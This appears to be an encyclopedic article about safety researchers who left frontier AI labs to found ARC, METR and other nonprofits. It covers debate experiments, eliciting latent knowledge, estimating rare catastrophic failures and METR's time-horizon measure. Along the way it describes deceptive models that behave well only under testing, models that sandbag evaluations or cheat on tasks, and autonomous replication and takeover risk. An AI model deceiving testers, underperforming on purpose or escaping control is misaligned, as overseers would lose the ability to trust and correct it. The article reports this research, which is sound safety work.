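# Safety researchers who left frontier AI labs and founded evaluators and nonprofits instead of labs

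## How safety researchers leave frontier labs, and where they go

Since 2021, several researchers who worked on safety or policy at the leading AI companies have resigned and founded organisations that study, test or forecast advanced AI without building it. Paul Christiano set up one of the first, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), after leaving OpenAI. METR, which measures what new AI models can do, grew out of ARC, and more organisations followed in the mid-2020s. Some who left the same companies founded competitors, the best known of which is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its founders had been Christiano's colleagues at OpenAI.

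Frontier labs are companies that train AI models among the most capable available. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety researchers work largely on alignment, getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. Much of that work is meant to prepare for superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

### What a safety team does

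An internal structure from 2019 gives a fairly plain picture. Geoffrey Irving (2019), in *Safety at OpenAI*, a set of slides from April of that year, divided the company into capability, safety and policy arms. The capability arm taught machines to do harder things, such as playing the computer game Dota or controlling robots. The safety arm had four teams:

- Reflection asked people questions about what is good and trained models on the answers, aiming for answers that people would still endorse after thinking them over.
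- Clarity tried to read what goes on inside a neural network.
- Robustness looked for ways in which a system with the right objective could still fail, for instance through accidents during training or bad behaviour on unusual inputs.
- Foresight studied how neural networks improve as they grow, partly to learn when human-level AI might arrive.

The policy arm worked to build trust between labs and between governments, and to hold OpenAI to its charter. In his slides, Irving justified this work by arguing that policy wins make room for technical safety to work.

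Safety teams now work much closer to the product. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment*, a 2026 job advert, describes a team that finds and fixes sources of misalignment in future Gemini models. The team also simulates risks that have yet to appear and uses interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) on practical problems, such as working out why a model misbehaved. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, a short outside directory entry, also lists groups at the company that block misuse and assess risk. Risk assessment includes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would make it a serious risk, such as acting on its own for long periods.

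Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that labs give researchers things that are hard to find elsewhere, including reinforcement learning at full scale and complete access to the internals of the best models. When he left Google DeepMind in 2023, he assumed that most of the safety research worth doing needed that kind of access. He now calls this "a bad take" and attributes it partly to groupthink inside the labs. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that safety work in a lab also speeds up AI progress overall. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct, but still found them morally uncomfortable to live with from day to day.

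### The routes out

Researchers who leave have to decide how much of that access to give up, and in return for what. They have repeatedly taken five routes, each with a well-known example.

- John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined another lab in August 2024 when he moved to Anthropic, a choice that he explained, as Data Center Dynamics reported, by a wish to deepen his focus on alignment.
- Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, founded a rival lab, meaning a new company that trains advanced models of its own.
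- Irving entered government, leaving Google DeepMind for what is now the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a state body that tests frontier models.
- Christiano founded a nonprofit, which Christiano (2021), in *Announcing the alignment research center*, introduced as his new full-time work.
- Mrinank Sharma, of Anthropic's safeguards team, spoke out alone in February 2026 with a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril".

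Public attention to individual resignations has varied widely. Fortune (2026) counted roughly 1 million views for Sharma's letter in 48 hours. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team on superintelligence, drew 6.1 million views in May 2024 with a post accusing the company of letting products take priority over safety. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 passed 100 million views within days, though Fortune judged that his argument was hardly new and that the political moment had changed. Coxon is also an unusual case because he had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and was leaving the industry altogether, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

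Most departures get far less attention. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, gave Fortune (2024) his estimate that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of human-level AI and that only about 16 remained by that August. He said they had left slowly and steadily, without coordinating.

Some people also take more than one route, or a variant of one. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR, a nonprofit someone else had founded. Christiano went from ARC to the US government, working at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026, five years after he left OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, appointed him to its board.

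### One circle at OpenAI

Irving, Christiano, Amodei and Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, all worked at OpenAI in the late 2010s, and their safety work overlapped closely. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a problem with training models on human approval. People can reward good work only if they can recognise it. Once a model is better at a task than its judges, it can learn to produce work that merely looks good to them.

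They proposed having AI systems help with the judging. Two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question, taking turns to make short statements, and a person then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each copy has a reason to expose the other's errors. They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. Suppose the human judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Debate between perfect players would then let that judge settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe this class is far larger than what the judge could work out alone. Debate is an early form of scalable oversight, which means supervising models on work that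 people cannot easily check, often with help from other models.

The theorem assumes perfect players, and nobody knew whether real arguments between imperfect ones would favour the truth. Irving hired Barnes into OpenAI, where she ran experiments to find out, with people playing every part. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* covers the work from the second half of 2019, done mainly by Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving. They took short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One problem is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the right answer and another a wrong one, before a judge who did not know the physics. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading.

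Free-form debates fell well short of that. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and steered the exchange away from the weak points in their case. The team responded with a stricter format in which each round narrowed the dispute to one claim from the round before, so that the judge ruled on a small claim at the end. Dishonest debaters then used vague wording and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. The team next added cross-examination, which let a debater question separate copies of the opponent, who could not confer, and show the judge any contradictions. Teammates stood in for the copies.

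A dishonest debater could still build an argument so large and tangled that neither side could find the flaw in it, and the rules treated any unrefuted argument as sound. Researchers now call this problem "obfuscated arguments", and it also threatens scalable oversight methods other than debate. Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the field still has no good solution.

Some of the people around this project later joined Anthropic. Amanda Askell, thanked in the write-up for helpful conversations, joined soon after the company's founding. Evan Hubinger, credited there with a worry about whether attacking an argument is easier than building one, became its alignment science lead.

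In the same interview, Irving recalled sketching out a disagreement with Amodei, a close colleague, on OpenAI's blackboards in 2018 or 2019. As Irving tells it, Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving expected this to break down somewhere beyond human level, where no existing data could show how the model would behave. This is only Irving's memory of an argument from some seven years ago, and he now runs an organisation that starts from his side of it.

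### December 2020 and January 2021

Irving was the first of the four to leave. He went to DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment Team, and Christiano took over managing OpenAI's alignment team.

The larger departure came at the end of 2020. On 29 December OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei was leaving after nearly five years, along with "a handful" of colleagues. They had told the company that their new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished them well and said he looked forward to working with them. Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann left at around the same time. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Askell in February. Nearly all of them joined Anthropic.

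Christiano left in January 2021. That spring, in *AMA*, a public online question-and-answer session, somebody asked him whether the departures had a common cause. He replied that he had left mainly to do more theoretical work, and would probably have gone sooner if Irving's exit had not left him in charge of a team. But he added that the timing was "not a complete coincidence". Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had left, which made staying less valuable to him and being outside more valuable. The upheaval also seemed a good moment to change the team's management, although he allowed that this might be a rationalisation. The alignment team continued under Leike, who had recently joined, and Christiano still thought OpenAI a good place for people who wanted to do applied alignment work.

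The two groups of leavers announced their new organisations within about a month of each other. Christiano introduced ARC on 27 April 2021. On 28 May, Amodei's group presented Anthropic as an "AI safety and research" company with $124 million in funding. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) put that sum at 6.5 times the average for a company's first major round of investment. Barnes's evaluation work came a little later. According to METR's *Paul Christiano*, a page on its former adviser and board member, METR began as a project inside ARC called ARC Evals. Former colleagues, several of whom had worked on research together, had thus started a frontier lab and two nonprofits.

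### Which organisations belong together

ARC, METR and a handful of later organisations were founded by people who had worked on safety or governance at a frontier lab, and none of them trains frontier models. Governance here means a lab's own rules and its dealings with governments and other labs, roughly the job of the policy arm in Irving's slides. The later organisations include Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts; AVERI, Miles Brundage's organisation for outside audits of AI companies; the standards group Guidelight; and Resolution, which Irving co-founded in 2026 to work on the alignment of superintelligence. METR is an evaluator, an organisation that tests other developers' models or safety practices and trains no frontier models of its own. ARC in its present form and Resolution do research instead.

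The description leaves out Anthropic, which trains frontier models, and the many AI safety nonprofits whose founders never worked at a frontier lab.

Irving is harder to classify because he resigned from a government post to start Resolution. He had left Google DeepMind in December 2023, started at the UK institute in April 2024 and stayed for two years, first as research director and then as chief scientist. He still belongs with the others because he had led safety teams at two frontier labs before entering government, and at Resolution he has returned to the alignment research he did there, now outside a lab. He left the institute because his partner was better off in the United States. His time in government changed his mind about what outsiders can do, and without it he might never have founded a nonprofit.

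Researchers are still leaving frontier labs to start nonprofits. In mid-2026 Rishub Jain left Google DeepMind and, with his former colleague Joshua Jacob, founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit that combines human and AI judges to check the behaviour of AI systems. Jain had worked on this combination at DeepMind, where a 2024 study found it modestly better than AI-only checking. The result discouraged some of his colleagues, but Jain thought there was much more to explore and continued in his spare time, paying for some of the computing himself. He later applied for a small research grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its staff asked him for a more ambitious proposal, and Sampura began with about $11 million in grants and pledges.

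## Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center

Christiano had long expected to return to theoretical work, and had stayed at OpenAI largely to start an applied alignment team. In his April 2021 question-and-answer session, he said the team would be useful however hard alignment turned out to be. If alignment was only moderately hard, he argued, the danger was that developers would rush it and do it badly, and an experienced team would be the best protection. If it needed big new ideas, someone inside the labs would still have to test and apply them.

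Christiano wanted ARC to devise an alignment algorithm, or at least parts of one, that worked in practice, that labs could adopt immediately, and that would leave them much better prepared for later problems. He would then publish it, talk to people at the labs, advise anyone who was pressing the labs to take alignment seriously, and consult for companies that wanted help. Even if no lab adopted it, he thought the field would be better off with a proposal that everyone felt good about. ARC could do this work without training a frontier model, but the plan relied on the people who train such models being willing to listen.

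Christiano was unusually hopeful, putting the odds at about 50-50 that someone could develop an algorithm that looked, on paper, as though it should work for aligning powerful systems. Most people around him thought it unlikely but were glad he was trying. His forecasts also seemed to leave time for several years of theory. His median date for AI that would make the world economy double every four years was 2065, with perhaps a 25% chance by 2040, though he asked readers not to hold him to either figure. Later that year he told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that there was a 5% or 10% chance of AI enormously speeding up most human work within ten years.

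ARC began with Christiano alone. He expected to hire about two researchers in 2021 and then, if things went well, to double the staff every year or two. Open Philanthropy gave the centre $265,000 in March 2022. The FTX Foundation, the charity attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave $1.25 million. After the exchange collapsed that November, ARC said it would return the money because it morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. By then ARC also housed Beth Barnes's evaluation project, which later became METR.

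### Proposing an algorithm and breaking it

Christiano had described his research method in a March 2021 blog post, *My research methodology*. He proposes an alignment algorithm, then tries to think of a scenario in which a developer follows it faithfully and still ends up with a badly misaligned model. If nothing known about machine learning rules the scenario out, he considers the proposal broken and starts again, even if the scenario is unlikely.

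This worst-case standard makes the work fast, since researchers can reject an idea in an afternoon without training a model. It also lets them think about systems that nobody can yet experiment on. But they may reject methods that would have worked. Christiano had made a similar mistake before. Between 2012 and 2014 he dismissed imitation learning, which trains a system to copy people, and largely gave up on machine learning approaches. He saw the error only when he tried to write down carefully why they were doomed. In 2021 he told questioners that he had regretted it every time he avoided a solution because it felt like cheating.

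ARC's first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu in December 2021, applies the method to a single problem. The report's example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, a network called the predictor, takes the current camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People watch the predicted footage and approve plans that seem to leave the diamond where it is.

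Suppose that under one plan a thief takes the diamond and fixes a picture of it in front of the lens. In the predicted footage, the diamond looks safe. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor had to account for the picture, so its internal calculations contain information about the theft. This information is the latent knowledge of the title, and the people in charge need a way to extract it.

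The natural remedy is a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. But two different kinds of reporter would answer all of those cases correctly. One translates the predictor's internal state into honest answers. The other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the footage fools people, and people cannot supply correct training answers for those cases.

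The report runs as a game between a builder, who suggests ways to train the honest reporter, and a breaker, who looks for a case where the method fails:

- The builder penalises complicated reporters, hoping that translation is simpler than simulating a human being. The breaker imagines a predictor that represents the world so strangely that translating it takes more machinery than simulating a person.
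- The builder penalises slow reporters, because simulating someone's reasoning should take a lot of computation. The breaker describes a world in which honest translation is slower still.
- The builder gives people AI assistants so that they can judge harder cases. The breaker waits until the predictor has outgrown the people and their assistants together.

None of the proposals worked, and in early 2022 ARC offered prizes for better ones. It received 197 entries and gave out $274,000, but nobody solved the problem. In 2026 Anthropic researchers still named the problem, alongside scalable oversight, as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise.

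The problem was also hard to study experimentally. One visitor to ARC found the idea philosophically sound but had trouble turning it into experiments on existing models (*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, 2025). That complaint seems fair, and it applies to the worst-case method generally. The method is very good at showing that a proposal fails, but much less useful to a lab that wants a technique it can implement.

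### Explaining a network without a proof

By late 2022 ARC had turned to the more basic question of what it would mean to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. A mathematical proof would suffice, but nobody expects to find one of manageable length for most facts about a large network. ARC instead looked for heuristic arguments, which give a best guess based on the structure of a calculation and can change when someone points out more structure. The starting assumption is that two quantities are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

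Number theorists have long reasoned this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If whether a number is prime were independent of whether the number two above it is prime, about one number in 430 would begin a twin pair. But this estimate leaves out the fact that if a number is odd, so is the number two above it. Allowing for that doubles the estimate. Allowing for divisibility by three then cuts it by a quarter, and the corrections for larger primes get smaller until the estimate settles near one in 325. That closely matches actual counts, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

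ARC's research rests on the belief that whenever a heuristic estimate turns out badly wrong, there should be some structural reason, and adding that reason to the argument should correct the estimate. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle".

An explanation of this kind might help with the diamond problem. In ordinary cases, the predictor expects to see a diamond on camera because there is a diamond in the vault. If researchers had that explanation in a form a computer could check, they could test whether it also accounted for each new prediction. A picture taped over the lens would produce the same footage by a different mechanism, so the check would fail. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection, but it remains little more than a hope. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview from 2026, ARC researcher Mike Winer wrote that nobody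 had turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture and that he could not begin to spell out how it would work.

### Failures too rare to sample

ARC has made more headway using the same tools to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic. A model that fails catastrophically on one input in a billion will fail about once a day if it handles a billion requests a day, but a tester who tries a million random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. After a million clean results, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about three in a million, which is 3,000 times the true rate.

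Knowing something about the model's structure can make the problem far easier. Suppose the failure happens only when three independent conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a thousand. Ten thousand samples per condition are enough to estimate each rate roughly, and multiplying the three rates gives one in a billion. *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center's review of its 2025 progress, gives a more extreme example in which three independent one-in-a-million conditions produce a failure rate of one in 10¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it.

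Real networks will not divide into parts so neatly. ARC expects that a full explanation of one could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to a person, so it wants an algorithm to read the explanation instead. Most other interpretability research aims for a partial understanding that people can follow.

The intended use is in training. Developers would build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, search for kinds of input that make catastrophes more likely, and train the model to lower the estimated probability. Ordinary sampling stops working for this once catastrophes become rare, because the samples no longer contain any to train against. A clever enough model might also fool the detector, and better probability estimates would not prevent that.

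In an early trial on real language models, ARC researchers compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from small transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots. According to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, the method inspired by heuristic explanations beat naive sampling but did not beat red-teaming, the active search for inputs that trigger the rare behaviour. Labs already use red-teaming as standard practice, so ARC had not yet given them a reason to switch. It could still argue that some dangerous inputs are too hard for any search to find.

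### Competing with random sampling

The team then went back to theory and simpler networks, this time with a definite target, which it calls the matching sampling principle. If a tester runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the result estimates the network's mean output with an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that every network architecture has an estimator that does at least as well in about the same computing time, provided it is given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation must be no longer than the network, up to a constant factor.

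The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not managed to define formally. Roughly, it must never assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and a crude structural argument puts its average output at 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would guess that the average is close to 1. ARC's estimator should count only the 100 checked cases and answer 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero for large n, until it receives a structural reason for the pattern. This counterintuitive rule fits the worry about deceptive models, because a model that behaves well whenever it is being tested would pass any number of random checks.

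The first draft of the principle was flawed because the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring the estimator to handle randomly chosen questions about the network. A more practical version also requires that finding the explanation take at most a constant factor longer than training the network did. If the two took equally long, safety would double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

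The best result so far came in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), with Christiano as one of the senior authors. They estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons with random weights, given random bell-curve (Gaussian) inputs. A multilayer perceptron is a simple kind of network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

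Their method follows the whole distribution of possible values from layer to layer, without ever running the network on an input. It describes the distribution with summary statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. At each layer, the algorithm multiplies by the weights, which changes the cumulants in a simple, known way, and then approximates the effect of the non-linear step with a polynomial series. Tracking higher orders makes the answer more accurate but slows the calculation.

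For a network n units wide, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². The team proved that its best algorithm takes time proportional to only n/ε², so at a width of 1,000 it is about a thousand times faster in theory, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial non-linearities and a fairly small error target. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and a standard non-linearity, the algorithms outperformed sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations.

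ARC's results were most encouraging for rare events. With N samples, a tester learns almost nothing about probabilities well below 1/N. With about the same amount of computation, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. The team also used only these estimates to train one small network to imitate another, although ordinary training worked at least as well.

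All of this concerns untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with training as the much harder inductive step. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm leaves those out. Deeper networks are also harder for it, and it often runs slower than sampling because nobody has tuned it for real hardware. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds.

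### Five years against the hopes of 2021

In 2021 Christiano thought there was a good chance of big improvements in alignment within a few years, and a good chance that leading labs would adopt them. ARC has not produced such improvements for labs to adopt, and its researchers say they are a long way from training a frontier model with their methods. Labs did take up ARC's evaluation work, which split off to become METR. Christiano's most widely used research is still reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training models on people's judgements that he helped make practical at OpenAI.

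Winer's overview shows how much work ARC has left. ARC wants to watch a model during training, record structure as it forms, turn the record into advice for an estimator, estimate the chance of catastrophe on realistic inputs, and train the model to reduce that chance. Only the estimators are in good shape. Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem in finding and using structure, and that continued failure there would be "a huge red flag". ARC has spent very little time on real-world data and, recently, about as little on deciding what a model should align to. Winer considers that decision the most neglected part of the agenda.

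ARC hopes to note each structure in a model as training creates it, because studying only the finished model could be hopeless in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it, and a model's weights might end up like that. To use this method on a frontier model, ARC would eventually need a lab's cooperation, since an outside nonprofit does not have access to the lab's training runs.

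I have no doubt the mathematics has improved.

Before 2025, ARC had no agreed way to tell whether an estimate was good enough. It can now test each method against sampling, which also makes failure easier to recognise. That mattered to Christiano when he returned as executive director in 2026, after two years mostly in government.

He explained the decision in *Returning to ARC*. Developers now train models to earn reward and penalise bad behaviour when they catch it, which may just teach models to avoid being caught. Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods would break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He admired much of the current research but thought its methods might well all fail together, in which case the research would only give people more time to develop another approach. He considered ARC's approach the most promising single backup.

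He described the agenda as two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and guessed that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

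The 10% figure is not strictly comparable with the 50-50 odds from 2021, which had no deadline and concerned whether a convincing algorithm could be found at all. The addition of a deadline is a large part of what has changed. ARC is now hiring someone to automate its research as quickly as possible.

### From ARC to government and the OpenAI board

Since 2021, Christiano has influenced the labs more through the positions he has held than through the algorithms he has developed. In 2023 he became one of the first members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that has no financial stake in the company but can elect some of its directors. He stepped down in April 2024 to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. According to his website, he was the technical lead there and at its successor, CAISI, where he worked on testing frontier models, including for abilities relevant to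 national security. When he returned to ARC, he kept a government post for one day a week.

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board in September 2026. According to the Foundation's notice, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining that board as well. His formal power comes from the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI, including the company. In his government role, he recuses himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which rules out much of the work he had been doing at CAISI.

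In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he believed OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He did not mean the move as an endorsement or a criticism of the company's safety practices, and he asked the public to judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

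In the statement, he argued that the danger was close because AI might fully automate AI research within several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, and six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade. Developers would be using training methods that reward models for getting results, with no reliable way to stop the models from pursuing the wrong goals. He estimated the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He thought governments would have to coordinate to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, but that developers could already do a good deal on their own by slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risks.

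Some readers suspected that the new job was already affecting his writing. One commenter on the forum copy, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, argued that he had softened his tone because he was now a director.

Christiano was blunter in November, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. He had changed his mind partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

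He also called on labs to stop improving their training algorithms for now. He said unsophisticated intruders had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. If the labs later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal their methods and race ahead. He thought fixing their security would take months, possibly 6 to 12. Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people shared his view. He said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he did not say what anyone's position was.

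## Beth Barnes and METR

While Christiano worked on theory, Beth Barnes used ARC as the base for a project to find out what the latest models could already do. She had studied scaling laws at DeepMind, which researchers use to forecast how deep learning systems improve as they grow. At OpenAI, besides running the debate experiments, she helped the company develop safety targets and checked code-writing models for misalignment before release, according to *Beth Barnes*, her official METR biography.

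Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start the ARC Evals project. By December 2023, it had become a separate nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), according to *The Autonomous Frontier* (Zero Shot Press, 2026). Barnes is its chief executive. In a 2024 interview, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, she told Filan that the basic mission was for the world not to be "taken by surprise by dangerous AI stuff".

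### Working backwards from a disaster

METR's dangerous-capability evaluations start from a scenario in which something could go very badly wrong. One early scenario was autonomous replication, in which a model acquires computers, copies itself onto them and keeps running against people's wishes. Barnes's team asked what a model would have to do to achieve this. For instance, it would need enough computing power, and might have to find criminals willing to rent it servers while a government tried to prevent that. The team then looked for legal, repeatable tasks that required the same skills.

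The most realistic test would be a project that takes several weeks and costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars per attempt. One expensive attempt might succeed or fail by luck, so METR instead uses a larger number of shorter, cheaper tasks. Each simplification makes the test less representative of the danger it is meant to measure, and much of the research goes into working out how informative the results still are.

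Barnes preferred whole tasks to narrow benchmarks because nobody knew which skill was holding models back. Exams are a fairly good guide to how well a person will practise medicine or law, but a much poorer guide to how well a model will. Whole tasks can mislead too. A research engineer from Anthropic scored nothing on one of METR's tasks after spending the entire time on an ambitious approach that failed. A simpler first attempt would have earned some credit.

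The project's early work included testing GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The testers worried most that they might miss abilities that a better prompt or extra training would bring out, so they forecast how quickly the public would get GPT-4 to do things the team had not managed. Users found fewer of these abilities than the team had expected.

That was reassuring, but Barnes told Filan that she still had no systematic way to rule out a trick nobody had tried. She would have been more convinced if testers had trained a model on many examples of a skill that a dangerous task clearly requires, such as noticing that a plan is not working, and the model had still failed to learn it. That would suggest a real upper limit. In most cases, though, models given enough examples did about as well as people.

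### Why test from outside

Barnes made the fullest case for outside scrutiny in a later interview with 80,000 Hours. Labs mostly tested models shortly before public release, which she thought was too late. By then a company has spent a huge amount on training, its staff want to use the model, and someone could steal it. She wanted labs to look at their best existing models before starting a big training run, estimate how close the next one would come to a dangerous threshold, and check whether the safeguards would be ready.

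She also pointed out that a company can withdraw a model from sale unless it has published the weights. Release at least lets outside experts examine the model and warn others. If a lab delays release while it trains something stronger, the public may find out too late. Barnes called this a "hot take", but it explains why she wanted outsiders to see what labs were using internally.

Universities were unlikely to build good tests. Barnes told Filan that the work requires organising many people and checking for tasks that are broken in silly ways, and that academics can get a fair share of the credit for publishing a data set without doing all that. METR found it easier to raise money to pay people for the work. Barnes had also seen little sign that the labs had excellent tests they weren't sharing.

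An outside tester still depends on what a lab will share. Barnes was worried about OpenAI's o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, with most of that reasoning hidden from users. Such a model could recognise a test and deliberately underperform, and a tester who saw only the answers couldn't distinguish a dangerous model doing this from a harmless one. METR later got access to this kind of reasoning for some OpenAI models. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI-assisted review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases of cheating.

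### How the time horizon works

METR is best known for the time horizon, which measures a model's ability by how long humans take to do the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. If nobody has finished a task, or nobody has tried it, a researcher estimates its length.

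The team then gives a model the tools to work on a computer and runs it on each task, typically six to eight times. Every attempt either passes or fails. Staff use keyword searches and other language models to find runs where the model may have cheated, and several people review those runs before settling the scores.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success for a task of any length:

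p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and p is the model's probability of completing it. METR fits the other two numbers, h and β, separately for each model to match the observed passes and failures as closely as possible. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, each doubling of length reduces the odds of success by the same proportion, whether the task grows from ten minutes to twenty or from five hours to ten.

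To find the horizon for any success rate, solve the equation for t:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is simply h. At 80% the bracket equals ¼. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts h for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. Its β is about 0.6. The 80% horizon is therefore 719 × (¼)^(1/0.6), which comes to about 71 minutes. The same two numbers give the rest of the curve:

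| Length of task for a person | Predicted success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The two horizons are so far apart because the curve is shallow. With a β of 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, or about three hours.

People often misread the figure. A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. It does not mean that the model can replace an experienced employee for 12 hours, because the tasks are self-contained and the people METR times start without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. The 50% success rate reflects both differences between tasks and inconsistent results on the same task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's horizon at the time, the model always succeeded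 on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From two seconds to a working week

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The team tested twelve language models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks, ranging from software questions that take a person a few seconds to research-engineering problems that take most of a day. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months, and an exponential curve fitted this growth far better than a straight line. If the trend continued, models would begin to succeed half the time on month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031.

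Progress then sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The new tasks changed some of the results considerably:

| Model | 50% horizon on the original tasks | 50% horizon on the enlarged set, with confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes (32–106) |
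| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes (74–201) |
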